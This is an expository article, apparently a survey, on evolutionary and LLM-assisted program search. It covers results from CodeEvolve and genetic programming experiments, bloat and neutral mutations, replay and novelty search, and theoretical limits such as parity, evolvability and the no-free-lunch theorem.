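| DomainSuffixPair.hashCode | 1.32 | 2.06 | Calculate the hash code directly |
| ApiName constructor | 0.85 | 1.85 | Cut the text at one point instead of splitting it |
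| ComposedApiName.equals | 1.16 | 1.39 | First check whether both items are the same object |
| FieldIdentifier.hashCode | 1.38 | 1.27 | Calculate the hash code directly |
| serializeRowInfo | 1.26 | 1.21 | Use plain text replacement instead of pattern matching |
| Mean | 7.12 | 15.22 | |
| Median | 1.32 | 1.85 | |

The mean speedup of 15.22 is so high mainly because of one function, filterMap. The mean for the other six functions is 2.7. The original filterMap searched through one list for every item in another, so two lists of 1,000 items could require a million comparisons. With a hash set, which can find an item almost immediately, the same job takes about 2,000 steps. An experienced programmer would probably make this standard improvement on seeing the code. But CodeEvolve found the slow function in a huge codebase and made the change without anyone first identifying the problem.

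These are also speedups of single functions. If filterMap took up 2% of an application's running time, making it 90 times as fast would shorten the total running time by just under 2%.

The results for GPU code in *EvoEngineer* (2025) are similarly uneven. One of the methods it compares, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced 89 working routines. Of these, 24 were slower than the baseline, another 43 were less than twice as fast, and only four were more than ten times as fast.

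It is hard to tell how much of CodeEvolve's lead over single requests came from evolution. The single requests went to Claude 4 Sonnet, while CodeEvolve used GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Mistral and an internal model. CodeEvolve also made many attempts and could test them. A fairer comparison would give the same models the same number of independent attempts and keep the fastest version that passed the tests.

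A separate experiment gives a better idea of what the parts of the system do. Borra and colleagues ran four versions for 20 rounds each on programs in Apex, Salesforce's own language. The basic version produced about 8 programs that passed all the tests, and the full version, which repairs failed proposals, produced 19.5. But the best program's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.942 to 0.950. With the additions, the search was much more reliable but didn't find much better programs, although a starting score so close to the maximum left little room to show improvement.

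CodeEvolve still accepts changes based on its tests and reviews. Borra and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis (checking code without running it) and review by a language model cannot fully establish that two programs behave the same way. A language model can often identify what code is for, so it is less likely than GenProg to delete a feature blindly, but selection still favors whatever scores well. InfoQ (2026) similarly warns that AlphaEvolve may produce fast code with subtle errors that the tests do not catch.

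## Measurements inside the search: why improvement slows

In 1958, Friedberg tested random changes to programs on a simulated simple computer. Each program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, and the tasks were very easy, such as copying an input bit to the output. His procedure kept two alternative instructions for each position, rather than a population of programs. It gave an instruction credit whenever a program containing it succeeded, and occasionally replaced one at random. The procedure learned some of the tasks, but Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have.

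Part of the trouble was deciding which instructions deserved credit, because an instruction is useful only in combination with others. Minsky also pointed to the more general problem that a small change to a program usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so a gradual search has little to guide it.

At a 1966 symposium on evolution at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger argued that if you randomly change the text of a computer program, you have practically no chance of even seeing what the new program would compute, because "it just jams".

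### How often a random edit does no harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often a program still passes its tests after an edit. For each of 22 programs that passed all their tests, they made at least 200 variants with each of three kinds of edit: copying a statement to another place, deleting one, or swapping two. They did the same with the instructions of the compiled programs. On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test.

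The share of edits that count as neutral depends on the tests, because a damaging edit counts as neutral if it passes them, as GenProg's bad patches did. Schulte and colleagues reduced this problem by editing only code that the tests run, but a test can run a statement without checking its result. For one audio encoder, 22.1% of the edits to compiled code were neutral under one set of tests and 72.3% under another. When a bubble sort program only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of edits were neutral.

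| Programs | Share of statements the tests run | Neutral edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sorting algorithms | 100% | 26.7% |
| 4 programs from software-testing research | 82% to 96% | 29.8% |
| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Seven of the production programs have a source-code figure of exactly 33.3%. Since the three kinds of edit were made in equal numbers, this looks more like an artefact than a property of seven unrelated programs. For example, one kind of edit may always have been harmless and the other two never. The sorting algorithms are a safer guide. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, and ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter. So perhaps a quarter of random edits to well-tested code are really harmless.

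Schützenberger was talking about changes to the letters of a program, most of which would stop it from compiling. Schulte and colleagues moved whole statements that already worked, so their result doesn't quite refute him. But nobody has to evolve programs letter by letter, and programs are much less fragile under sensible edits than he supposed.

Neutral edits can be useful. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using any test that revealed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug.

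They also applied up to 250 neutral edits in a row to an insertion sort program, discarding every variant that failed a test. The programs got longer and a growing share of further edits were neutral, although the experiment rewarded neither change. When the researchers banned variants longer than the original, the share of neutral edits still rose, but only slightly.

### Bloat

The same thing happens on a much larger scale in genetic programming, where programs keep growing without a matching gain in score. *Going Back to our Roots*, a position paper by Timmis, Amos and colleagues from about 2005, describes this bloat as present throughout genetic programming and nearly unlimited unless the user caps program length. Most of the added code has no effect. For example, if one input to an OR is always 1, the output is always 1. The branch that supplies the other input can grow to thousands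 of instructions, and no change inside it will affect the output.

Inert code spreads because it protects offspring from damage. Suppose two programs have the same 100 working instructions, and one also has 900 inert ones. Crossover picks the place to change at random. In the short program it always hits working code and usually does damage. In the long program it hits inert code nine times out of ten, and the child then scores exactly as well as its parent. Long programs therefore leave more good children, even though the extra code doesn't raise their own scores.

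But inert code also makes helpful changes rarer. If one in 10,000 changes to working code is an improvement, the short program needs 10,000 children on average to find one. The long program needs 100,000, and each may take longer to run.

### Runs of up to a million generations

Most genetic programming runs last tens or hundreds of generations, so they show only the beginning of this process. William Langdon's runs were far longer. He followed the example of Richard Lenski, whose laboratory had bred bacteria for more than 60,000 generations and kept finding beneficial mutations.

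In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) used a small logic problem with six inputs, two of which determine which of the other four to output. A program's score was the number of input combinations, out of 64, that it answered correctly. He used a population of 500, with tournament selection, crossover and no mutation. Runs could last 10,000 generations but stopped early if a program reached a million instructions.

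In a typical run, every program in the population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. At generation 500, one typical program had 16,831 instructions, of which 141 affected the output. The largest program at generation 4,000 had 328,723 instructions, and the run hit the size limit at generation 5,355. The working code sat in a small core next to the output and hardly changed for thousands of generations. Sections that gave the same answer for every input surrounded the core and shielded it from almost everything below them. In the 500 generations after the population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in shielded code.

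Langdon also ran ten populations of 50 without a size limit, for up to 100,000 generations, and some programs grew to more than 100 million instructions before shrinking again. Once programs are so big that crossover almost never changes the working core, every child has the same score, so selection can't favor any of them and the average size drifts up and down at random. He expects bloat to end when programs reach roughly the population size times the size of the working core, or about 250,000 instructions for the populations of 500.

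One hope for crossover was that evolution would assemble programs from building blocks, good pieces of code that spread through the population and combine. Langdon looked for subtrees that solved the whole problem on their own, because a program with several of these could pass on a complete copy. For several thousand generations, he found almost exactly one per program, which was the program itself. Crossover should have inserted one complete program into another about 60 times in some 1,500 generations, but the resulting double programs did not spread. This is evidence against the copying of complete solutions, but weaker evidence about smaller useful pieces, which he did not count in this way. A six-input problem also may not need many such pieces.

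These runs also can't show how fast improvement slows, because a program's score can't rise once it gets all 64 answers right. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, therefore used a problem with a graded score, approximating the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. With populations of 4,000, the search typically made more than a thousand improvements over several thousand generations and was usually still finding better programs near the end. Some runs with a population of 48 reached a million generations.

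The search kept finding improvements, but they got smaller and rarer. In nine of the ten runs with 4,000 programs, the best program was within 0.01 of the right answer at all 48 points, and most of the average errors were below 0.0001. Few users would care about further improvement. It is encouraging that evolution can refine a formula for so long, but this is quite different from adding a new ability to a program.

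### How a change gets lost

Langdon's more recent explanation for the slowdown is that a change deep inside a program can disappear before it affects the output, even if none of the code is completely inert. Most operations discard some information about their inputs. If an addition gives 8, for example, the inputs could have been 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A deep change has to survive a long series of such operations, and it can be lost at any of them. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, calls this failed disruption propagation.

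For example, the expression 5 + (x + 3) × x × (x − 1) × (x − 2) might be tested at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2, and a mutation might change the 3 to a 4. The table shows each step of the calculation, from the mutation outwards.

| Step | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Tests still affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + 3 becomes x + 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 6 | 3 |
| Multiply by x | 0 | 4 → 5 | 10 → 12 | 2 |
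| Multiply by x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 → 12 | 1 |
| Multiply by x − 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The mutated program has the same score as its parent, so the score gives selection no information about whether the mutation was good or bad. A fourth test, x = 3, would reveal the change, because the output there goes from 41 to 47.

More tests help only up to a point, though. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) generated random formulas with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep in a formula seldom affected its score, even with 1,501 tests. Rounding is a common reason that the effect of a change is lost in such calculations. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.001 to 100,000 gives exactly 100,000.

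To rule out rounding as the whole explanation, Langdon repeated the experiment with whole numbers. He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) in ten runs of 1,000 generations, each with a population of 50,000. He took one large program from each run and replaced the value calculated at each position with a random number, separately for each of the 20 tests. Of the 9.7 million replacements, 99.7% left the program's output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value had about the same effect as replacing it, which makes sense if the next step multiplies it by zero.

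Each extra level of nesting hid 18% to 28% of the changes that reached it. At that rate, only 0.1% to 2% of changes survive 20 levels, and these programs were 33 to 663 levels deep. No change made more than 31 levels from the output affected the output.

These programs are extreme because nearly half of the runs at this population size solved the problem within 50 generations, so most of the 1,000 generations produced bloat. The smallest of the ten programs had 771 instructions, and 7.5% of changes to it were visible. PushGP's programs start out much shorter, so it is unclear how much this loss contributes to its failures.

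The format of the programs also matters. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved lists of up to 4 million instructions to predict a chaotic series of numbers. Long programs were again insensitive to most changes, but almost none of their instructions lost information; they mostly moved it between storage locations. The search typically found hundreds of improvements late in the runs. These results complicate the simple explanation that every step loses a little information.

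### What this means for large programs

A moderate share of neutral changes probably helps evolution, as with the unused gate in the exclusive-or example. But if 99.7% of changes don't affect the score, the search mostly wanders at random. Langdon concludes that beyond five to seven levels of nesting, most individual changes no longer affect the score.

Invisible changes take little computation to evaluate. If the computer detects that a change's effect disappears before it reaches the output, it can stop and copy the parent's score. This reduced the computation in the Fibonacci runs by a factor of 27 to 41. The shortcut helps the search discard useless children faster, but it does not make useful ones more common.

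Langdon (2024) reports that ordinary C and C++ code also tends to be less sensitive to edits when it is deeply nested, and he suggests that this is one reason companies test software in small modules. In a large system, the effect of a bug, like that of a mutation, can disappear before it reaches the output, then reappear when a customer uses a different input.

Langdon considers two direct remedies. The search could make its changes close to the output, but then most of a large program would never adapt. Or the user could measure results inside the program, closer to where the changes occur. In *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), Langdon also proposes replacing the single deep program with many shallow ones, side by side, connected by shared memory. Most code would then be within 10 to 100 levels of something that affects the score. His example has 1,300 small programs with an average depth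 of about nine levels. In 2024 he called a similar design a "mangrove".

This proposal has not yet been shown to work for evolving complex software. It also leaves open what each small program should be rewarded for. In ordinary software, a programmer can write tests for each module because someone has already decided what the module is for. If the user of an evolutionary search has to make those decisions, the user still does much of the design work. In about 2005, Timmis and colleagues judged that useful evolved programs were limited to the equivalent of 50 to 250 lines of code unless people engineered modules into them.

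### Rewarding simpler skills first

A 2003 experiment shows how much intermediate rewards can matter. Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Programs earned extra time by performing logic functions on numbers. The hardest function was "equals", which outputs 1 in each position where two binary numbers have the same digit. It is the opposite of exclusive-or and takes at least five NAND operations.

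"Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only "equals". The two sets of populations differed only in the rewards, so the simpler functions were almost certainly the reason. No single simpler function was essential, since "equals" still evolved in some populations whichever one the researchers stopped rewarding.

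The experiment is often cited, correctly, as evidence that evolution can build complex features. For evolving software, the result of 0 out of 50 is at least as important. Lenski and colleagues knew which simpler functions to reward because logic functions are well understood. Nobody has a comparable list for most large programs. Formal work on deceptive problems shows that rewarding the wrong intermediate skills can lead a search away from the goal.

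Even in the successful populations, some mutations that lowered a program's fitness when they appeared later helped its descendants compute "equals". A program's current score was therefore a poor guide to what its descendants could become.

### When success becomes likely

A replay experiment can measure this directly. The researcher saves the whole population at various points in a run, restarts evolution many times from each point with different random numbers, and counts how often the new runs succeed. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) cites an earlier replay study in Avida where one harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving a simple form of learning by 64 percentage points. The mutation that produced the learning came 26 steps later.

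Ferguson and Lalejini then applied the method to an introductory programming exercise in which a program must label a number "small" if it is below 1,000, "large" if it is above 2,000, and neither if it is in between. They used a deliberately modest set-up of 500 programs, lexicase selection and 200 generations. Only three of 1,000 runs found a solution, and in 529 the best program got stuck solving exactly 75% of the training examples.

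They replayed the three successful runs 100 times from every generation up to the solution, which comes to more than 36,000 extra runs.

| Run | Solution found | Largest jump in the chance of success | Best score at that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Generation 75 | 1% to 40%, generation 39 | Stayed at 75% |
| B | Generation 120 | 5% to 62%, generation 93 | Rose from 75% to 76% |
| C | Generation 172 | Generation 170 | Had been stuck at 99% |

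In run A, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but this had no substantial effect on the chance of success. The important change came 11 generations later, when the best score stayed the same. In run C, the chance of success sometimes fell sharply as evolution went on.

A jump from 1 success in 100 to 40 in 100 is far too large to be luck. But the evidence comes from three runs on one task, and Ferguson and Lalejini have not yet identified what caused the jumps. In run A, the main line of descent had no mutation at generation 39, so the cause may have been elsewhere in the population or in which programs became parents. Replays also can't be used to guide a search in progress, because measuring the chance of success takes longer than finishing the run.

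### Searching for novelty instead

If the score is such a poor guide, the search can ignore it. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The computer keeps an archive of past behaviours and rates each new candidate by how far its behaviour is from the most similar ones.

One experiment compared novelty search with an ordinary search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, which rewarded robots for driving into dead ends next to it. Novelty search ignored distance to the goal and rewarded robots for finishing in places that others had not reached. Some of the robots it produced eventually reached the goal. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and the ordinary search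 in 3 of 40.

The maze's walls helped, however, by limiting the number of new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could reach new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the goal. The user also had to choose final position as the behaviour to compare. With programs, the obvious choice is to compare outputs, but there are vastly more ways to produce a new wrong answer than places in a maze. Novelty search can get around a misleading score when the interesting behaviours are few enough to explore, which is hard to achieve with a large program.

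## Theory: which problems evolution can solve as they grow

A programming language with 32 instructions allows 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs of 20 instructions. Making the programs ten instructions longer multiplies that number by 32¹⁰, or about a million billion. No computer could test more than a tiny fraction of these programs.

This proves little about evolution, though it would be a decisive argument against blind guessing. PushGP solved Fuel Cost in half its runs while testing only a tiny share of the possible programs. Evolution's success depends on whether the scores of wrong candidates lead the search towards a right one. Theorists have studied this with problems simple enough to analyse exactly.

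### Three problems with 100 bits

Suppose the user wants one particular string of 100 bits, and the search keeps only one string at a time. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Theorists call this the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, for one parent and one child.

If every correct bit adds a point, the search is quick. When s bits of a 100-bit string are wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least s/(100e), where e is about 2.718. Such a mutation takes about five attempts when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when only one is. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this estimate to prove that the total number of evaluations for n bits grows no faster than n log n. The usual approximation is e × n × ln n, or about 1,250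 evaluations for 100 bits. A fuller formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070.

If only the complete string earns any points, all the other strings tie, so the search accepts every change and wanders at random. In *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, Doerr (2020) cites a proof that the search then needs about 1.58 × 2ⁿ evaluations on average, which is slightly slower than independent random guessing. For 100 bits, that would take about 60 trillion years at a billion evaluations per second.

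A score can also lead the search away from the solution. Suppose each wrong bit adds a point, but the completely correct string gets the highest score of all. The search climbs to the string with every bit wrong, and then has to flip all 100 bits in a single mutation, which has a 1 in 100¹⁰⁰ (10²⁰⁰) chance of happening. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, point out that trying every string takes only 2ⁿ steps for n bits. All three problems have the same number of candidates, but evolution is far faster than exhaustive search on the first and far slower on the third.

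### Schemas and building blocks

John Holland offered an early explanation of how a genetic algorithm could make use of partial success. He considered patterns, which he called schemas, such as 1\*\*0\*1, where an asterisk matches either bit. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives a slightly generalised version of Holland's schema theorem. If m strings in the population match a pattern, the expected number in the next generation is at least

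m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − p)ᵒ

Here f is the average score of the strings that match the pattern, F is the average score of the whole population, and L is the length of a string. c is the probability of crossover, and p is the probability of mutating a bit. The pattern has o fixed bits, and d is the distance between the first and last of them. The formula assumes that a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score.

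For example, suppose that 50 strings of 101 bits match a pattern with three fixed bits and score 20% above average. Crossover has a probability of 0.7 and mutation 0.01. If the fixed bits span a distance of 5, the next generation should contain at least 56 matching strings on average. If they span a distance of 80, that minimum drops to 26, because crossover is much more likely to cut between them.

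Short patterns with few fixed bits and good scores therefore tend to spread. The building-block hypothesis is that genetic algorithms succeed by combining these patterns, called building blocks. The hypothesis does not follow from the theorem, because the formula counts copies of one pattern and leaves out how crossover joins it to others. The formula also covers only one generation, after which the population and its average scores have changed. It holds for any fitness function, including the one that leads to the string with every bit wrong.

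White defends the mathematics of the schema theorem against some critics. The original theorem gives only a lower bound, but Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions by also counting the patterns that crossover creates. White still considers the building-block hypothesis too vague to prove or disprove as it stands, and rejects a stronger version in which the search always converges on the patterns with the best average scores.

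In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Holland and Stephanie Forrest tested the idea on the Royal Road, a problem they had designed to suit crossover. Each string had 64 bits in eight blocks of eight and earned points only for blocks made up entirely of ones. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average. A simple hill climber, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless it scored worse, needed about 6,200.

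The genetic algorithm lost to the hill climber because of hitchhiking. When a string completed a new block, its descendants took over the population and carried along the string's wrong bits elsewhere. Good blocks in other strings disappeared before crossover could combine them. Mitchell and her colleagues calculated that an idealised genetic algorithm that never lost a block would beat the hill climber by a factor roughly equal to the number of blocks. Crossover can help in principle, but an ordinary genetic algorithm did not benefit from it even on a problem designed to favour it.

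### When the parts interact

In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry measured how well genetic programming works when parts are useful only in combination. They used trees that compute nothing. Each leaf has a label such as X1 or X2, or the opposite, not-X1 or not-X2. The leaves are read from left to right, and only the first leaf from each pair of opposites counts. In the ORDER problem, a tree earns a point for each pair where the leaf that counts is the X rather than the not-X. For example, the leaves not-X3, X1, not-X1, not-X2, X4 score 2, for X1 and X4.

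In the TRAP problem, the pairs score in groups of three. A typical trap works like this:

| Pairs in the group with X first | Score for the group |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |

Starting from nothing, each step towards the best answer lowers the score until the last one. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

Ondas and colleagues used crossover without mutation and, for each problem size, looked for the smallest population that succeeded in all 30 runs. On ORDER, with 5 to 100 pairs, the number of evaluations grew as a low power of the number of pairs. On TRAP, with only 6 to 33 pairs, the number of evaluations appeared to grow exponentially. Someone who knew the groups could solve the largest TRAP problem in at most 88 tries by testing all eight combinations in each of the 11 groups. Ordinary crossover has no information about the groups, so it keeps breaking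 them up.

Six problem sizes can suggest exponential growth but can't prove it. It is also unclear how deceptive the tested problem was. The published formula has a constant, 0.25 in the table above, for the gap between the false peak and the true one. Ondas and colleagues report setting it to 1, which would give every incomplete group a score of zero. Unless this is a misprint, their TRAP was more like a Royal Road with blocks of three, so the scores of incomplete groups were uninformative rather than misleading.

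They also added irrelevant leaves to an ORDER problem with 20 pairs. Even 40 kinds made the search only slightly harder, although they greatly increased the number of possible trees. This is further evidence that the size of the search space is a poor measure of difficulty.

### Proven running times

Theorists have proved how the number of evaluations grows with problem size for some simple programs. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018) surveys this work, most of which concerns a search with one parent, one child and no crossover.

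One target is the AND of n inputs, which outputs 1 only if every input is 1. If AND is the only operation available, the search needs on the order of n log n evaluations. The problem resembles the easy 100-bit problem because each new input improves the score. With ten inputs, a program that uses one of them is wrong on 511 of the truth table's 1,024 rows. Using two reduces the errors to 255, and using nine reduces them to 1.

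The proof assumes that every evaluation checks the whole truth table, which doubles in size with each extra input. If evaluations check only a reasonably sized sample of rows, the search stops too early. For example, a program that uses only 20 of 100 inputs outputs 1 on about one row in a million. It is right on almost every row, so it will probably pass every test in the sample even though it isn't the function the user asked for.

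The result also depends on which operations and inputs the user supplies:

- If the search can use negated inputs as well, a program may combine an input with its own opposite. It then always outputs 0, which is wrong on just one row. Programs like this score so well that the search almost certainly fails to find the exact AND in polynomial time.
- If the search can use OR as well as AND, Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming*, proved that polynomial time is still enough. Their proof needs a limit on program size and, as Lissovoi and Oliveto explain, a mutation that can delete whole branches.
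- *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) extends the work to sets of operations that can express any logic function. There the guarantee is an arbitrarily small error, not an exact solution.

Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, proved similar results for wiring graphs. Evolving an AND of n inputs from D available gates takes at most on the order of n × D⁵ evaluations if the search accepts only improvements, and n × D⁴ if it also accepts children that tie with their parent. These are upper limits, so the difference between them doesn't prove that accepting ties helps, but it did help in their experiments, which supports the idea that neutral mutations are useful.

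Exclusive-or with many inputs, also called parity, outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Theorists have proved that a simple search for it using exclusive-or gates almost certainly needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the number of inputs. This holds for both trees and wiring graphs.

Partial solutions earn no credit. A program that ignores even one input is right on exactly half of the rows, whatever operations it uses, because flipping that input always changes the right answer but never changes the program's output. A program that uses 99 of 100 inputs correctly and ignores the last therefore scores no better than one that always outputs 0. The two-input circuit in the worked example was easy only because there were so few wirings to try.

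These proofs leave open whether a cleverer search, with a large population and crossover, might do better on parity.

### What can evolve at all

In a 2009 paper, Leslie Valiant proposed a much more general definition, which he called evolvability. He measured a candidate's performance by how often it agrees with an ideal function on the inputs it is likely to receive. A class of functions is evolvable if some procedure of mutation and selection can get as close as desired to any ideal function in the class. The population, the number of generations and the number of test inputs can grow no faster than polynomially with the size of the problem. The definition allows any efficient mutation procedure.

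Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to learning using only correlational statistical queries, as *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) summarises. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and receives the average of its product with the target function, accurate to within some tolerance (*Classification Under Misspecification*, 2020). The learner never sees an individual example with its right answer. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence still holds when the target slowly changes.

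Feldman's result is encouraging because it turns any learning method of this kind into an evolutionary one. However, the mutation procedure has to carry out the learning method, so the result is not evidence that ordinary random edits would work. The result also limits all evolution in Valiant's sense, which can produce only what can be learned with these queries.

Parity falls outside the limit. Suppose the ideal function is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such functions, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all possible input combinations, so their correlation is zero. A proposed function can therefore have a correlation of more than t with at most 1/t² parity functions. With a tolerance of 0.001, one query can eliminate at most a million of the 10³⁰ candidates, so finding the right one takes on the order of 10²⁴ queries. *Evolution and Computational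 Learning Theory* (2013) reports that parity cannot be learned efficiently even with unrestricted statistical queries.

Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one equation in binary arithmetic, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for the unknown subset. An average score discards the information needed to do this. Lexicase selection uses individual examples, so Valiant's definition does not strictly cover it. But it uses them only to compare programs, and a parity program with one wrong input passes half of the examples, as does a program with 50 wrong inputs.

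Ordinary software contains some components of this kind, such as checksums and encryption, where an almost correct version is no better than a wrong one. Nobody has measured what share of a typical large program behaves this way, so we don't know how often evolution would run into the obstacle the theorem identifies.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well. On that average, evolution does no better than guessing, or than a method that deliberately prefers low scores.

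This is because the scores in most of these assignments have no pattern, so the scores of tested candidates contain no information about the rest. Real fitness functions have patterns. A patternless table of pass or fail for all 100-bit strings would take about 2¹⁰⁰ bits to store. Any fitness function that fits on a computer is therefore extremely unusual, and an average over all possible functions is almost irrelevant to it.

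The theorem is more of a problem for the hope that evolution could work without any knowledge of the task. A search can beat guessing only if its mutations and scores suit the problem, which the user has to arrange or get by luck.

### Information per evaluation

We can also compare these problems by how much information the search can get from one evaluation. An evaluation with two equally likely results provides one bit, and one with 2ᵏ equally likely results provides k bits.

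| Result of one evaluation | Most it can provide |
| --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Number of tests passed, out of 200 | 7.7 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of 200 tests | 200 bits |
| A gradient for a million parameters | A million numbers |

The search normally gets much less information than these maximums. If one candidate in a million passes, a pass-or-fail evaluation provides only about 0.00002 bits on average, because the result is almost always the same. The AND and parity problems also differ in how much information an evaluation provides. With n inputs and only AND gates, the score can take n different values, whereas with exclusive-or gates it can take only two, one of which means the search is over.

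Selection discards more information, because the (1+1) algorithm uses a score only to decide whether to keep the child, so each score provides at most one bit. Even if every comparison provided a full bit, the algorithm would need about 100 evaluations to identify 100 unknown bits. On the easy problem, it needs roughly ten times as many.

A gradient lists how much the score would change if each adjustable number in a system, or parameter, were increased slightly. For a neural network, calculating the whole gradient takes a few times as much computation as a single evaluation. Calculating it by changing one parameter at a time would take a million evaluations for a million parameters. A small random mutation of all million parameters typically changes the score by about a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and it is as likely to worsen the score as to improve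 it.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a candidate, so following it can also lead to a false peak. But where gradients exist, they make each evaluation far more useful.

Most code doesn't have a useful gradient. An instruction either adds or multiplies, with nothing in between, so there is no slope to measure. Even the numbers in a program often have no useful gradient. The Fuel Cost program, for example, divides by 3 and rounds down. If the 3 becomes 3.001, the result for an input of 14 is still 4, so the slope is zero. For an input of 30, the result jumps from 10 to 9, so there is no slope at that point. A pass-or-fail test has the same problem, because its result stays constant until it flips.

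Researchers can sometimes get around this by replacing each instruction with an adjustable blend, such as 60% addition and 40% multiplication. The blend has a gradient, but turning it back into ordinary instructions may spoil the result. They can also give up ordinary code and train a neural network to do the task.

### Estimating the cost of a longer program

Few people have tried to measure how the effort needed to evolve a program grows with its difficulty. Stimpson (2018) did so in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, using programs that sort a list of numbers. He varied the instructions and the number of variables, and recorded the median number of generations before a working program appeared. He also generated random programs to estimate what share worked without any evolution.

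The number of generations was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the share of programs that worked. With a set of just two powerful instructions, increasing the number of variables from 2 to 20 made working programs 620 times as rare. By this rule, the number of generations should have risen by a factor of about 25, the square root of 620, but it rose by a factor of 44.

Stimpson did not compare evolution directly with guessing, but his figures make it possible. Each generation had 20 programs.

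| Instructions | Variables | Share of random programs that work | Median evaluations, evolution | Median evaluations, guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made loop and compare-and-swap | 2 | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Ready-made loop and compare-and-swap | 20 | 1 in 470,000 | 212,000 | 328,000 |
| Simpler instructions only | 2 | 1 in 31 million | 699,000 | 21 million |

Evolution was nine times slower than guessing on the easiest version and about 30 times faster on the hardest. We would expect this from a square-root rule, under which evolution's advantage grows as solutions become rarer, but the search also takes longer.

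Stimpson then extrapolated to longer programs. He imagined a language with ten possible statements and assumed that the number of working programs grows as the square root of the number of possible programs.

| Statements needed | Possible programs | Working programs | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 80 | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 160 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

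He concluded that evolving even a 160-statement program is hopeless on any hardware, although a competent programmer could write one in a day or two.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption about working programs, which he did not prove. He took it from the sorting experiment, where the number of working programs grew slightly faster than the square root. But in that experiment he changed the number of variables, not the length of the program that the task required. In the extrapolation, each additional required statement makes working programs about 3.2 times as rare. If the factor were 2, a 160-statement program would still take about 10²⁴ generations, which is far too many, but if it were 1.2, the program would take a feasible two million or so. Nobody knows the factor for useful software, and it probably varies widely between tasks.

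The square-root rule is also doubtful at this scale. Stimpson checked it on programs where at least one random candidate in about 50 million worked, but here it is extrapolated to one in 10⁸⁰. His other experiments show that the rarity of solutions alone does not determine how long a search takes. In one, the search had to set ten numbers to their highest value, 1,000, and the score was the number set correctly. Only one candidate in 10³⁰ was a solution, so the rule would predict around 10¹⁵ generations. The search took about 143,000, because it could improve each number separately.

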